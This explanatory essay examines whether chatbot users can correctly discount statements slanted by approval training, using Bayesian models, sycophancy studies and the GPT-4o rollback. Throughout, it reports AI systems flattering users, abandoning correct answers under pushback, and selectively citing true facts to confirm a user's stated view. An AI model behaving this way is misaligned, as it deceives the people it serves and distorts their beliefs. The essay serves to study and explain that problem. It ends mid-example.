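# Can users correctly discount AI statements they know were shaped by approval training?

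## What does approval training do to a chatbot's statements, and what is a correct discount?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. In approval training, which happens before release, people rate a model's answers or choose between them, and developers tune the model to give more of the kinds of answers people prefer. This mostly makes chatbots better, because people like accurate and useful answers. But people also like agreement, so a chatbot tuned on their ratings can agree with users or flatter them more than the evidence warrants. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

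A user who knows that approval training shaped a chatbot's statements is like someone reading a reference letter from the candidate's friend. The letter still carries information, but less than a stranger's letter would. A discount is the reduction in weight that a reader gives a statement because of its known lean. The evidence on whether chatbot users discount well is unsettled. Some experiments suggest that warnings change people's opinion of a chatbot but not its influence on them, while others suggest that users already allow for the lean. Interpreting either result requires a standard for a correct discount, which depends on what the training does to the statements.

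### How ratings turn into answers

A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large body of writing (pretraining), then trains it further on examples of good responses to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). Approval training usually comes after that. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then trains a separate model on these choices, the reward model, which assigns a score r to any answer. A common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

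P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

The reward model's score predicts what raters would choose, so it favours truth only as far as raters recognise and reward it. The slant arises where they don't. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed an idealised case. Tuning multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the tuning, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a chatbot used to endorse a user's mistaken claim 20% of the time and correct it 80% of the time,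 and the reward model scores endorsement one point higher. With β = 1, the odds of endorsement increase by a factor of about 2.7, and its share rises from 20% to about 40%. If the share had started at 1%, the same advantage would have raised it to just under 3%. The increase in percentage points is largest when the untuned model gave both answers fairly often, which is a reason to expect more slant on contested questions than on the multiplication table.

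### Do raters reward agreement?

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument or a poem when the user said they liked it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

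To see whether human ratings could be responsible, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but the raters' preference for it was fairly mild, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

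A second test looked sharper. For 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues let the reward model behind Claude 2 score a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a truthful one. The agreeing answer beat a bare correction 95% of the time. Some of that must reflect a preference for elaboration over curtness, because a correction with an explanation usually won. Even so, on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still beat the explained correction 45% of the time. Human crowd-workers likewise chose the explained correction most of the time, and less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconception, so nobody was flattering them. They could not look anything up, and sometimes they could not tell a good argument from a bad one. (The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, each the best of 4,096 attempts.)

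Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia later took questions in which the user voices a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large pools, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So correcting the user earns the higher reward on most questions of this kind, and a reader who treated every agreeable answer as uninformative would misjudge what the training does.

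### A dispute over the source

Approval training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of small open models at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

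Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a different result in OLMo 3, one of the same model families. The share of correct answers that the model dropped under pushback rose from 12% to 32% at the preference stage, even though the training pairs contained no examples of caving and no human rater had chosen between them. In the half of the data responsible for most of the increase, the preferred answers came from a larger model and the rejected ones from a smaller, much less sycophantic one. In a second family, Tülu 3, the same stage lowered the rate slightly.

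Some of this conflict comes from measuring different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two of them across 13 versions of open models. After pretraining alone, every model already shifted its answer toward a claim in the prompt. Abandoning a stated answer merely because the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every version with later training. Yang and colleagues also concede that other companies' models wrote much of the fine-tuning data they studied, and those models had been through preference tuning. Human approval may therefore have influenced the data through those models, in ways outsiders cannot trace.

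It is also unclear whether "seeking approval" describes the behaviour at all. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models factual questions, each with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim was attributed to a credible outside source than when it came from the user. They also followed the user's claim about as often when told that only a private grader would see the reply. In both cases the models were told that only correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user. Still, the result matters because someone who thinks only of flattery will be on guard after voicing an opinion, but not after pasting in a mistaken claim from an expert or an article.

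### Two slants

Slant here means a statement's systematic lean toward the approved answer, the one somebody would like to hear. Who that is matters a great deal.

One slant is toward the individual user's stated view. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out that this slant can favour opposite stances on the same topic, depending on which stance the prompt signals, so it has no fixed political or factual direction. Batista and Griffiths (2026) give an everyday example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. If you ask a chatbot whether movies are getting longer or it's just you, then ask whether they are getting shorter, it is likely to agree with you both times. The user can expose this slant by asking again from the other side, or by asking without revealing a view.

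The other slant is toward what raters in general approve. Every user gets the same slant, so asking again from the other side doesn't expose it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects earlier findings that raters and the models trained to imitate them favour longer answers, and that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), raters were more likely to reject toxic answers and slightly favoured a positive, supportive tone, though the chosen and rejected answers overlapped heavily. The slant also depends on who does the rating. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of ratings and found that people did not appear to favour polite answers or ones with more ethical considerations in general arena data, but did in the other collections.

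On political questions, approval can even become the measure of fairness, as in the title of *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). Equal approval from opposing camps may be a good goal, but an answer that achieves it can still misstate the evidence when the evidence favours one camp.

The two slants call for different discounts, so a careful reader could correct for one and miss the other entirely. To correct for the slant toward the user, a reader should discount agreement, but this slant gives no reason to discount disagreement. To correct for the slant toward raters, a reader should discount inoffensive or evenly balanced wording, even in answers to a neutral question.

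### How the slant became public knowledge

Most of this stayed in technical papers until April 2025. On 24 April, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT‑4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the chatbot conspicuously agreeable. It praised users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

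OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said it had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the button signal. The explanation does fit a still untested conjecture by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia that training yields more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person may share the prompt's mistake.

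The checks before release failed. Some expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly" off, but a small group of users liked it in a trial, and OpenAI gave that more weight than the testers' unease. OpenAI thus treated user approval, which had helped to produce the slant, as evidence that nothing was wrong.

### What a correct discount is

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and then a chatbot endorses it. The endorsement would justify moving to, say, 80% if the chatbot were impartial, but only 60% given its slant. The correct discount therefore takes the reader to 60%. A naive reader, who treats the statement as impartial, goes to 80%. Someone who has heard about the slant and goes to 70% has under-corrected, because the slant still affects their belief. Someone who stays at 50% has over-corrected by ignoring the evidence the endorsement does provide, and so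 has anyone who drops to 40% because they assume a flatterer's endorsement is evidence against the claim.

The likelihood ratio determines the correct discount. It is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. General suspicion is not enough to determine that ratio, and awareness of a bias doesn't reliably correct it. A 1994 survey by Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib (2010), found that forewarning people about a bias sometimes removed its effect and sometimes left them adjusting too little.

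A user might know four things about the slant: that it exists, its direction, its size, and whether it affects the answer on the screen. The public learned from the GPT‑4o affair that the slant exists, but a correct discount requires knowing more than that.

Users can often tell the direction of a slant toward their own views by rereading the prompt to see which view they revealed. This is harder when they revealed it through a leading question or earlier in the conversation. The direction of a slant toward raters is harder to know, because few users know who the raters were.

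The correct size of the discount is even harder to work out. In Shapira and colleagues' tests of in-context updating, Claude Opus 5 abandoned its own answer for one the user suggested in 21% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so the figures mix sycophancy with sensible revision, but a reader who applied the same discount to both models would probably be wrong about at least one. The right size can also vary by task for a single model. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that one benchmark ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers and another ranks it as the least, because one tests factual rebuttals and the other tests personal advice. An update can also change the size without warning. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

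In an individual answer, "You're right" reads the same whether the user is right or the slant produced it. The firmness of the chatbot's earlier answer doesn't help much either. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative, most models with later training gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. The slant can also occur without any false statement. In a review of 70 papers, Ye and colleagues list selective evidence and omission among its forms, and they found far fewer papers on these than on chatbots openly giving in on facts.

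In an experiment by Batista and Griffiths, participants tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 while a chatbot supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In one condition, the chatbot had instructions to pick examples that fitted both the participant's current guess and the true rule. Only 8.4% of those participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw examples chosen without regard to their guess and 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot with no instruction to confirm anything. Participants in the confirming condition could have checked every example and found nothing wrong. To discount the examples correctly, they would have had to know which ones the chatbot would have given someone with a different guess.

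## How would a perfectly rational reader discount a slanted statement?

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives an example in which one user hints that the evidence for intermittent fasting is strong, another hints that the diet is mostly a fad, and the assistant tells each that she's right. Each user sees only her own conversation and has to decide how much to trust "you're right" when the assistant might have said it even if she were wrong.

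A perfectly rational reader would use Bayes' rule, which is easiest to state in odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false). She multiplies her old odds by the statement's likelihood ratio to get her new odds, and finding that ratio is the hard part.

### A chatbot that sometimes just agrees

Suppose a user asks, "Intermittent fasting works better than ordinary dieting, doesn't it?" Her question suggests she believes the claim, but privately she gives it a 50% chance. With probability s, the chatbot agrees with the claim whatever the evidence. Otherwise it reports its evidence, which points to the right answer with probability q. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a chatbot similarly, as a mix of sycophantic and impartial replies.

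Let s = 0.6 and q = 0.8. The chatbot then agrees in 60% of cases regardless, and in the other 40% it agrees when its evidence supports the claim:

P(agrees if the claim is true) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92

P(agrees if the claim is false) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

The likelihood ratio is 0.92/0.68, or about 1.35, so the user should move from 50% to 57.5%. A naive reader treats s as zero, so she uses a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and moves to 80%.

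The user should move only to 57.5% because flattery makes up a larger share of the agreements than of the replies. The chatbot agrees in 80% of conversations like this one, and in 60% it would have agreed whatever the evidence, so three agreements in four carry no evidence. Those three should leave her at 50% and the fourth should take her to 80%, which averages 57.5%. Keeping 40% of the naive reader's 30-point move, on the grounds that 40% of the replies report evidence, would take her too far, to 62%. For someone who starts at 50%, the correct move is (1 − s)/(1 + s) times the naive one. That is a quarter of it here, and even an s of 0.2 removes a third of the naive move.

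The value of 0.6 falls within the 50–70% that Chandra and colleagues take as a rough estimate for leading models, based on a 2025 benchmark called SycEval, but that range may be too high for this purpose. Batista and Griffiths report that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of the benchmark's cases but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The 58.2% also includes cases where the model gave in to the user and reached a correct answer, and a chatbot that was honestly reconsidering the evidence might have made some of the same changes.

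A user who is unsure of s can still read a single reply correctly, because only her average estimate matters. If she thinks s is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, she should treat the reply exactly as if s were 0.6. (The problem gets harder over a long conversation, where each reply is also evidence about s.)

### Disagreement keeps its full weight

Now suppose the chatbot replies that fasting is no better than ordinary dieting. In this example it can only say so when it is reporting evidence:

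P(disagrees if the claim is true) = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

P(disagrees if the claim is false) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 against the claim, which lowers the user's probability from 50% to 20%. The slant cancels out because it makes this reply less likely by the same factor whether the claim is true or false. The naive reader also ends at 20%, which is correct for this reply.

A perfectly rational reader would therefore discount an approved answer heavily and an unwelcome one not at all. Someone who hears that chatbots flatter people and then trusts all their replies less is making a mistake, because she also discounts the replies that the slant could not have produced.

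Blanket distrust would be the right response if the chatbot's evidence were poor, because both of its answers would then deserve less weight. With q = 0.6, which might be more realistic for a contested question, even an impartial chatbot should move the user only to 60% or 40%. If the same chatbot also had s = 0.6, its agreement should move her only to 52.5%, while its disagreement should still move her to 40%. So a user who doubts the chatbot's competence should discount both answers, and if she also suspects flattery, she should discount its agreement further.

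Disagreement from the chatbot keeps its full weight only if evidence alone can produce it. Suppose that, whatever the evidence, the chatbot still agrees in 60% of cases but disagrees in another 10%, perhaps because its developer overcorrected for flattery. The likelihood ratio for disagreement then falls from 4 to about 2.1, and the user's confidence in their own view should drop to 32% instead of 20%.

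Cheng and Reshidi describe another way this could happen, with no reward for agreement or disagreement as such. In their model, a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. A reliable chatbot's answers depend less on what the user already believes, so they tend to be bolder. The company can make a less reliable chatbot look similar by exaggerating its answers, which means pushing them away from the user's view. That is the company's best policy if users check every answer at the same rate. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy becomes sycophantic for at least some answers, because those close to the user's view are checked less. The model assumes a strategic company, and no one has shown that developers behave this way. But it suggests that checking only the surprising answers is a bad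 habit, since the one-sided discount implies that the agreeable ones need checking more.

If training slants an AI toward answers that raters in general approve of, the approved answer may contradict a user whose opinion is unpopular. She should then discount the AI's disagreement.

### A test for the discount

A reader can check whether her discount is correct before she sees the reply. The average of the beliefs she might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, should equal her current belief. If she expects the reply to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident.

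In the example, the chatbot agrees 80% of the time and disagrees 20%. The informed reader's average belief after hearing the answer is 0.8 × 57.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 50%, which is where she started. The naive reader's average is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, so just asking the question moves her belief, on average, toward the view she voiced.

The table compares five ways of interpreting the same chatbot's statements. The last column gives the average squared gap between the reader's belief and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better.

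| Reader | After agreement | After disagreement | Average belief | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 80% | 20% | 68% | 0.268 |
| Correct discount (s = 0.6) | 57.5% | 20% | 50% | 0.228 |
| Assumes s = 0.9 | 51.6% | 20% | 45.3% | 0.230 |
| Discounts both answers equally | 57.5% | 42.5% | 54.5% | 0.238 |
| Ignores the chatbot | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

The naive reader does worse than someone who ignores the chatbot. The reader who wrongly assumes s = 0.9 over-corrects, so her average drifts away from the view she voiced. But her mistake does little harm, because most of the information here is in the disagreements, which she reads correctly. Blanket distrust does more harm. It also makes the reader drift toward her own view, because she gives too little weight to the replies that would have pulled her back.

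The no-drift test can reveal a wrong discount, but passing it doesn't prove that the discount is right, because someone who ignores the chatbot also passes without learning anything. For the discount to be right, a reader's beliefs must also match the facts after each kind of reply. Of the claims she rates at 57.5% after hearing agreement, 57.5% should turn out to be true.

An experimenter who applies the test to real users must measure drift relative to the view each user expressed. Suppose all users start at 50% and read naively, and half suggest that fasting works better while half suggest that it doesn't. The first group's average belief that fasting works better rises to 68% and the second group's falls to 32%, so the overall average is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. In their model, the chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user voices,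 and the user takes them for impartial evidence. Her belief in each hypothesis stays the same when averaged over the hypotheses she might have voiced, but in any actual conversation she becomes more and more confident in the one she did voice.

The test also assumes that users' starting beliefs were reasonable. If claims that users consider 50% likely are true 70% of the time, evidence should raise their confidence on average, and that rise would not be a sign of bad discounting.

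### When the statement is a number

Chatbots also mark essays, estimate prices and judge a plan's chance of success. In the simplest case, the statement is the sum of three parts:

statement = true value + slant + noise

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to mark her essay out of 100. Essays by students like her average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. The chatbot's marks are 10 points too high on average, with random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. It gives her essay 88.

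The student should first subtract the known slant, which leaves 78. But 78 is still too high an estimate, because a mark so far above the average probably owes something to lucky noise. If the true values and the noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate lies between 60 and 78, and the weight on the corrected mark is

w = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise) = 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5

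So she should believe 69. A naive reader would skip the subtraction and believe 74.

Now suppose the slant averages 10 points but varies from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 10 and no relation to the essay's quality. She should still subtract 10, but she should also give the mark less weight, because she can't tell how much flattery it contains. The variance of the slant is added to the variance of the noise, so the weight drops to 100/300, or one third, and her estimate drops to 66.

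A perfectly rational reader who knows the exact slant can fully correct for it if different assessments still lead to different statements. If a chatbot adds 10 points to every essay's mark, she can subtract 10 to recover the mark an impartial chatbot would have given. She can't do this in the yes-or-no case, because "you're right" can follow either favourable or unfavourable evidence. She also couldn't recover the impartial marks if the chatbot gave every passable essay a 90.

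A slant toward the user's own number works differently, since its size depends on how far that number is from the chatbot's own estimate. *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, 2016) models a worker who learns his manager's opinion before reporting his own, and who then reports something between the two. Suppose, similarly, that a user puts her business plan's chance of success at 80% and the chatbot says 70%. If she knows that it always moves halfway from its own estimate to hers, she can work out that its own estimate was 60%. This is further from her view than the chatbot's reply was, so correcting for the slant should make her take the disagreement more seriously.

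To undo the slant, she has to know how far the chatbot moves toward her view. If it moves a quarter of the way, its own estimate was about 67%, and if it moves three quarters of the way, its own estimate was 40%. The manager in Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's model faces the same problem, because how much the worker shades his opinion depends on how hard he has worked, which she can't observe directly. She can estimate his real opinion but not recover it exactly.

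A model can honestly move its answer toward the user's belief, because what she already knows may be evidence. Cheng and Reshidi allow for this by calling an answer sycophantic only if it is closer to the user's prior belief than the model's best estimate is, when that estimate already takes her prior belief into account.

### What discounting can't recover

Even a perfectly rational reader learns less from a slanted chatbot than she would from an impartial one with the same quality of evidence. Her average squared error is 0.250 if she ignores the slanted chatbot, 0.228 if she discounts it correctly, and 0.160 if the chatbot is impartial. Correct discounting therefore gives her only about a quarter of the improvement she would get from an impartial chatbot.

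If a reader only has to pick a side, the discount doesn't help. The naive and the informed reader both side with the claim after agreement and against it after disagreement, and both are right 62% of the time, compared with 80% for someone using an impartial chatbot. But the informed reader knows how often she will be wrong, which matters when a mistake would be serious. If each should act only when at least 70% sure, the naive reader will act on every agreement and be wrong in 42.5% of those cases, while the informed reader will wait for better evidence.

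Economists studied this kind of loss in organisations long before chatbots. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subjective performance evaluation gives workers an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion. *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss wants to know a number X. An employee can work to get a good estimate of it, and the boss has a noisier one. If nobody will ever learn the true X, she can only reward the employee for coming close to her own estimate. If he can find out what she thinks, he will be rewarded for repeating it, and she learns nothing new about X from the effort he spends finding out. Even if she discounts his report perfectly, she doesn't get the estimate he would have produced by studying the problem.

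Raters in approval training are in a similar position when they can't check an answer, since they can only compare it with what they already believe. The parallel is imperfect, though. Overcoming Bias points out that a boss in this model should hide her opinion until the employee has reported, whereas real bosses of yes-men tend to make theirs clear. Chatbot users also often state their view in the question.

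Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to avoid incentive contracts so that workers have less reason to be dishonest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Both remedies change what the speaker is paid for. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried something comparable on a language model. They sampled a group of answers to each question and, without using human ratings, rewarded an answer for being more common in the group than the group had predicted. The model's rate of changing its answer under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

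In Prendergast's setting, the speaker distorts his report to match the listener's opinion. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that a listener's suspicion of bias can also make an honest speaker distort hers. His adviser sees evidence that is usually right and tells a listener "yes" or "no". A good adviser wants what the listener wants, while a biased one always wants the listener to lean toward yes. They meet twice. In the second meeting the adviser has no reputation left to protect, so a good adviser tells the truth and a biased one always says yes, as in the fasting example. If the adviser has a 40% chance of being good and her evidence is right 80% of the time, then by Morris's formula the listener should think "yes" is 57.5% likely to be correct after hearing a yes and 20% likely after hearing a no.

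In the first meeting, the adviser must also consider whether the listener will trust her in the second. If advisers behaved in the first meeting as they do in the second, a yes would damage the adviser's reputation even if it proved correct, because biased advisers say yes more often. The listener's confidence that she is good would fall from 40% to 35% if her yes turned out right, and to 12% if it turned out wrong. A no would raise that confidence to 100%, whether or not the answer was right.

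A good adviser who wants to be heard next time therefore has a reason to say no when her evidence supports a yes. In Morris's example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She might recommend it anyway so that the policy maker doesn't take her for a racist and dismiss her later advice. But the listener knows that good advisers do this, so a no is weaker evidence. If good advisers said no half the time when their evidence supported a yes, and biased advisers still always said yes, a no would move the listener only to 40% instead of 20%. Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough compared with the first, the first round of advice conveys no information.

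The listener's beliefs still pass the no-drift test. Morris notes that these incentives can destroy information but "cannot bias the decision", since the listener allows for them. Suspicion can also lead biased advisers to give less biased advice to protect their reputations.

Something similar can happen with a chatbot even if it doesn't care about its reputation. If raters mark down answers that remind them of a prejudiced speaker, training could teach the model to avoid those answers even when the evidence supports them. But Morris's result applies only to expert judgement that the adviser can't prove. If she could show afterwards what evidence she had seen, her concern for her reputation could keep her honest.

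## Can a rational reader who knows of the slant still be misled?

A conversation is harder to interpret than a single reply. The chatbot's answers depend on what the user says, and what she says depends on its earlier answers. She also has to use the same replies both to learn about the world and to estimate how often the chatbot flatters her. Chandra and colleagues simulated such conversations in February 2026 and concluded that even an ideal Bayesian who knows about the flattery can become certain of something false. They are right, but the risk they found for that reader is small, and a short proof shows that it must be small.

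### How the model works

A user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. In fact they are safe. Any single data point favours safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says "safe" 70% of the time.
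2. The chatbot privately looks at two new data points.
3. The chatbot reports one data point to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

In the third step, the chatbot is sycophantic with probability s and impartial otherwise. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two data points at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot gives the report that would most raise a trusting user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated. In one version of the model, the sycophantic chatbot may invent this report, while in the other it can only choose which true data point to mention, as a chatbot that cites real sources can choose which ones to cite.

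The naive user assumes that s is zero, so each report multiplies her odds in favor of the conclusion it supports by 3/2. She reaches 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety.

The informed user knows everything about how the chatbot works except s, and she starts out considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply she updates her beliefs about both vaccines and s. Suppose she says "dangerous" and a chatbot that may invent facts reports a data point suggesting that vaccines are dangerous. Averaged over s, the probability of that reply is 80% if vaccines are dangerous and 70% if they are safe. Her belief that they are dangerous therefore rises to 53%, while the naive user's rises to 60%, and her estimate of s rises from 0.5 to 0.56. If the chatbot had contradicted her, she would have given the reply its full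 weight and lowered her estimate of s to 0.33.

Chandra and colleagues varied s in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value. They counted how often the user's confidence in the falsehood reached 99% at any point, which they call catastrophic delusional spiralling (false certainty, for short). They chose the settings somewhat arbitrarily. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, a stricter threshold lowers all the rates but doesn't change the pattern.

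### What the simulations found

Even an impartial chatbot sometimes produces false certainty, because noisy evidence can point the wrong way for a long time. For a user who rightly trusts such a chatbot, the standard random-walk formula gives a false-certainty rate of about 0.7% over 100 rounds. The table compares the four pairings of chatbot and user with this baseline.

| Chatbot | Naive user | Informed user |
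|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Above the baseline from s = 0.1, reaching 50% at s = 1 | Far lower; above the baseline from s = 0.1 to 0.5, then falling |
| Selects among true facts | Lower than with invented facts, but above the baseline from s = 0.1 | Lower than for the naive user; above the baseline from s = 0.2 |

The figure is 50% because, when s = 1 and the chatbot may invent facts, no evidence from the world reaches the user. She talks herself into one answer or the other, and each is equally likely.

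Knowing about the slant makes a large difference. PPC Land notes that the vertical axis for informed users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive ones. The remaining excess over the baseline is statistically significant, but with 10,000 runs per setting and rates this low, a gap of about a quarter of a percentage point is enough to reach significance.

The excess disappears at high values of s because constant agreement reveals that the chatbot is flattering the user. The informed user then discounts nearly everything it tells her and stays near 50%, so she avoids the false belief but doesn't learn the truth. A chatbot that flatters her less often is more dangerous because it sometimes contradicts her, and each contradiction makes it look more honest. After one contradiction, the likelihood ratio she assigns to the next agreement rises from 1.14 to 1.22. An unlucky user might hear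 real but misleading evidence from a chatbot that seems frank, and then take its flattery too seriously.

### Why selected truths can mislead her more

An informed user was more likely to become falsely certain with a chatbot that only selects truths than with one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect, and the rates of agreement are consistent with this. At even odds, an impartial chatbot agrees with the user half the time. A sycophantic chatbot that can invent facts always agrees, but one that must choose between two true data points can agree only when at least one of them fits the user's view, which happens 74% of the time. Because this is closer to the impartial rate, the user needs more rounds to tell the selective chatbot from an impartial one.

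A second reason is probably that she stops changing her belief once she detects invented agreement, which carries no evidence, but selected agreement does carry some. If she says vaccines are "dangerous", a sycophantic but truthful chatbot will find a data point to support her 84% of the time if they are dangerous and 64% of the time if they are safe. She is right to adjust her belief slightly each time, but because the evidence is noisy, these adjustments will sometimes lead her to the wrong conclusion.

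But she will also reach the truth more often than she would with a heavily sycophantic chatbot that invents facts. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reran the model and added a friend who talks to the user afterwards. When the user was informed and the chatbot stuck to true facts, the friend ended up about as close to the truth as when the chatbot was impartial, within the simulation's error. So the higher rate of false certainty doesn't mean an informed user would be better off with a chatbot that makes things up.

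### A ceiling on false certainty

Probability theory limits how often any chatbot can make a reader nearly certain of something false if she starts at even odds and understands how the chatbot works. By Bayes' rule, if she becomes 99% sure at some point in a conversation that vaccines are dangerous, what she has heard by then must be at least 99 times as probable if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. Because this holds for every such conversation, her overall chance of ever becoming that sure must also be at least 99 times as high if vaccines are dangerous. That chance can't exceed 1, so if vaccines are safe, it is at most 1/99, or about 1%.

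This is a case of Ville's inequality (1939). Fowlie (2021) gives a general form for Bayesian readers in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, in which the chance that belief in the truth ever falls to p is at most p/(1 − p) times the prior odds in favour of the falsehood. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the conversation, the rule for ending it or the skill of the flatterer. Pruss (2012) writes in *How likely am I to be misled?* that it holds "no matter how carefully the experiment is set up" against the truth, as long as the reader has the likelihoods right.

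An informed user doesn't know s, which weakens the guarantee. Gherardi (2024), in *Frequentist bounds for Bayesian sequential hypothesis testing*, states the theorem for a true hypothesis that completely fixes the probabilities of the data. "Vaccines are safe" doesn't do that, because the probabilities of the replies also depend on s. The ceiling of 1 in 99 therefore applies to the average rate over the values of s that she considered possible, weighted by how likely she thought each was. The rate at any single value can be higher. If she had spread her belief evenly over eleven values, the proof would guarantee only that the rate at each value is at most 1 in 9.

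The published curves fit this. The simulated informed user meets the conditions of the proof, so her rate, averaged over s, should be no more than about 1%. The top of the chart's axis shows that her rate stays below 1.5% even at the worst value of s when the chatbot may invent facts. The naive user's rate of 50% is about fifty times the 1% limit, which is possible only because she is wrong about the chatbot.

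The ceiling is higher for someone who already leans toward the falsehood. If the user starts out 90% sure that vaccines are dangerous, her chance of reaching 99% can be as high as 1 in 11. Milder errors can also be common, since a reader who starts at even odds could become 75% confident in the falsehood up to one time in three.

Small errors can even be the usual outcome. In an example from *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Alice gives a 10% chance that a die is loaded to favour five, and it is. Her next roll has an 80% chance of lowering her belief to 9.6% and a 20% chance of being a five, which raises it to 11.8%, so her belief rises slightly on average. Similarly, a conversation can't push an informed chatbot user away from the truth when averaged over the chatbots she considered possible.

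### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to a famous example in economics, in which a prosecutor persuades a judge even though she understands exactly how he is trying to do it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can choose any investigation, but he has to report the result honestly.

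The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation, and would convict only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation were perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. It then points to guilt in 60% of cases (the 30% who are guilty and another 30% who are innocent). The judge knows that half of the defendants it incriminates are innocent, but she convicts them all because a 50% probability of guilt is enough for her.

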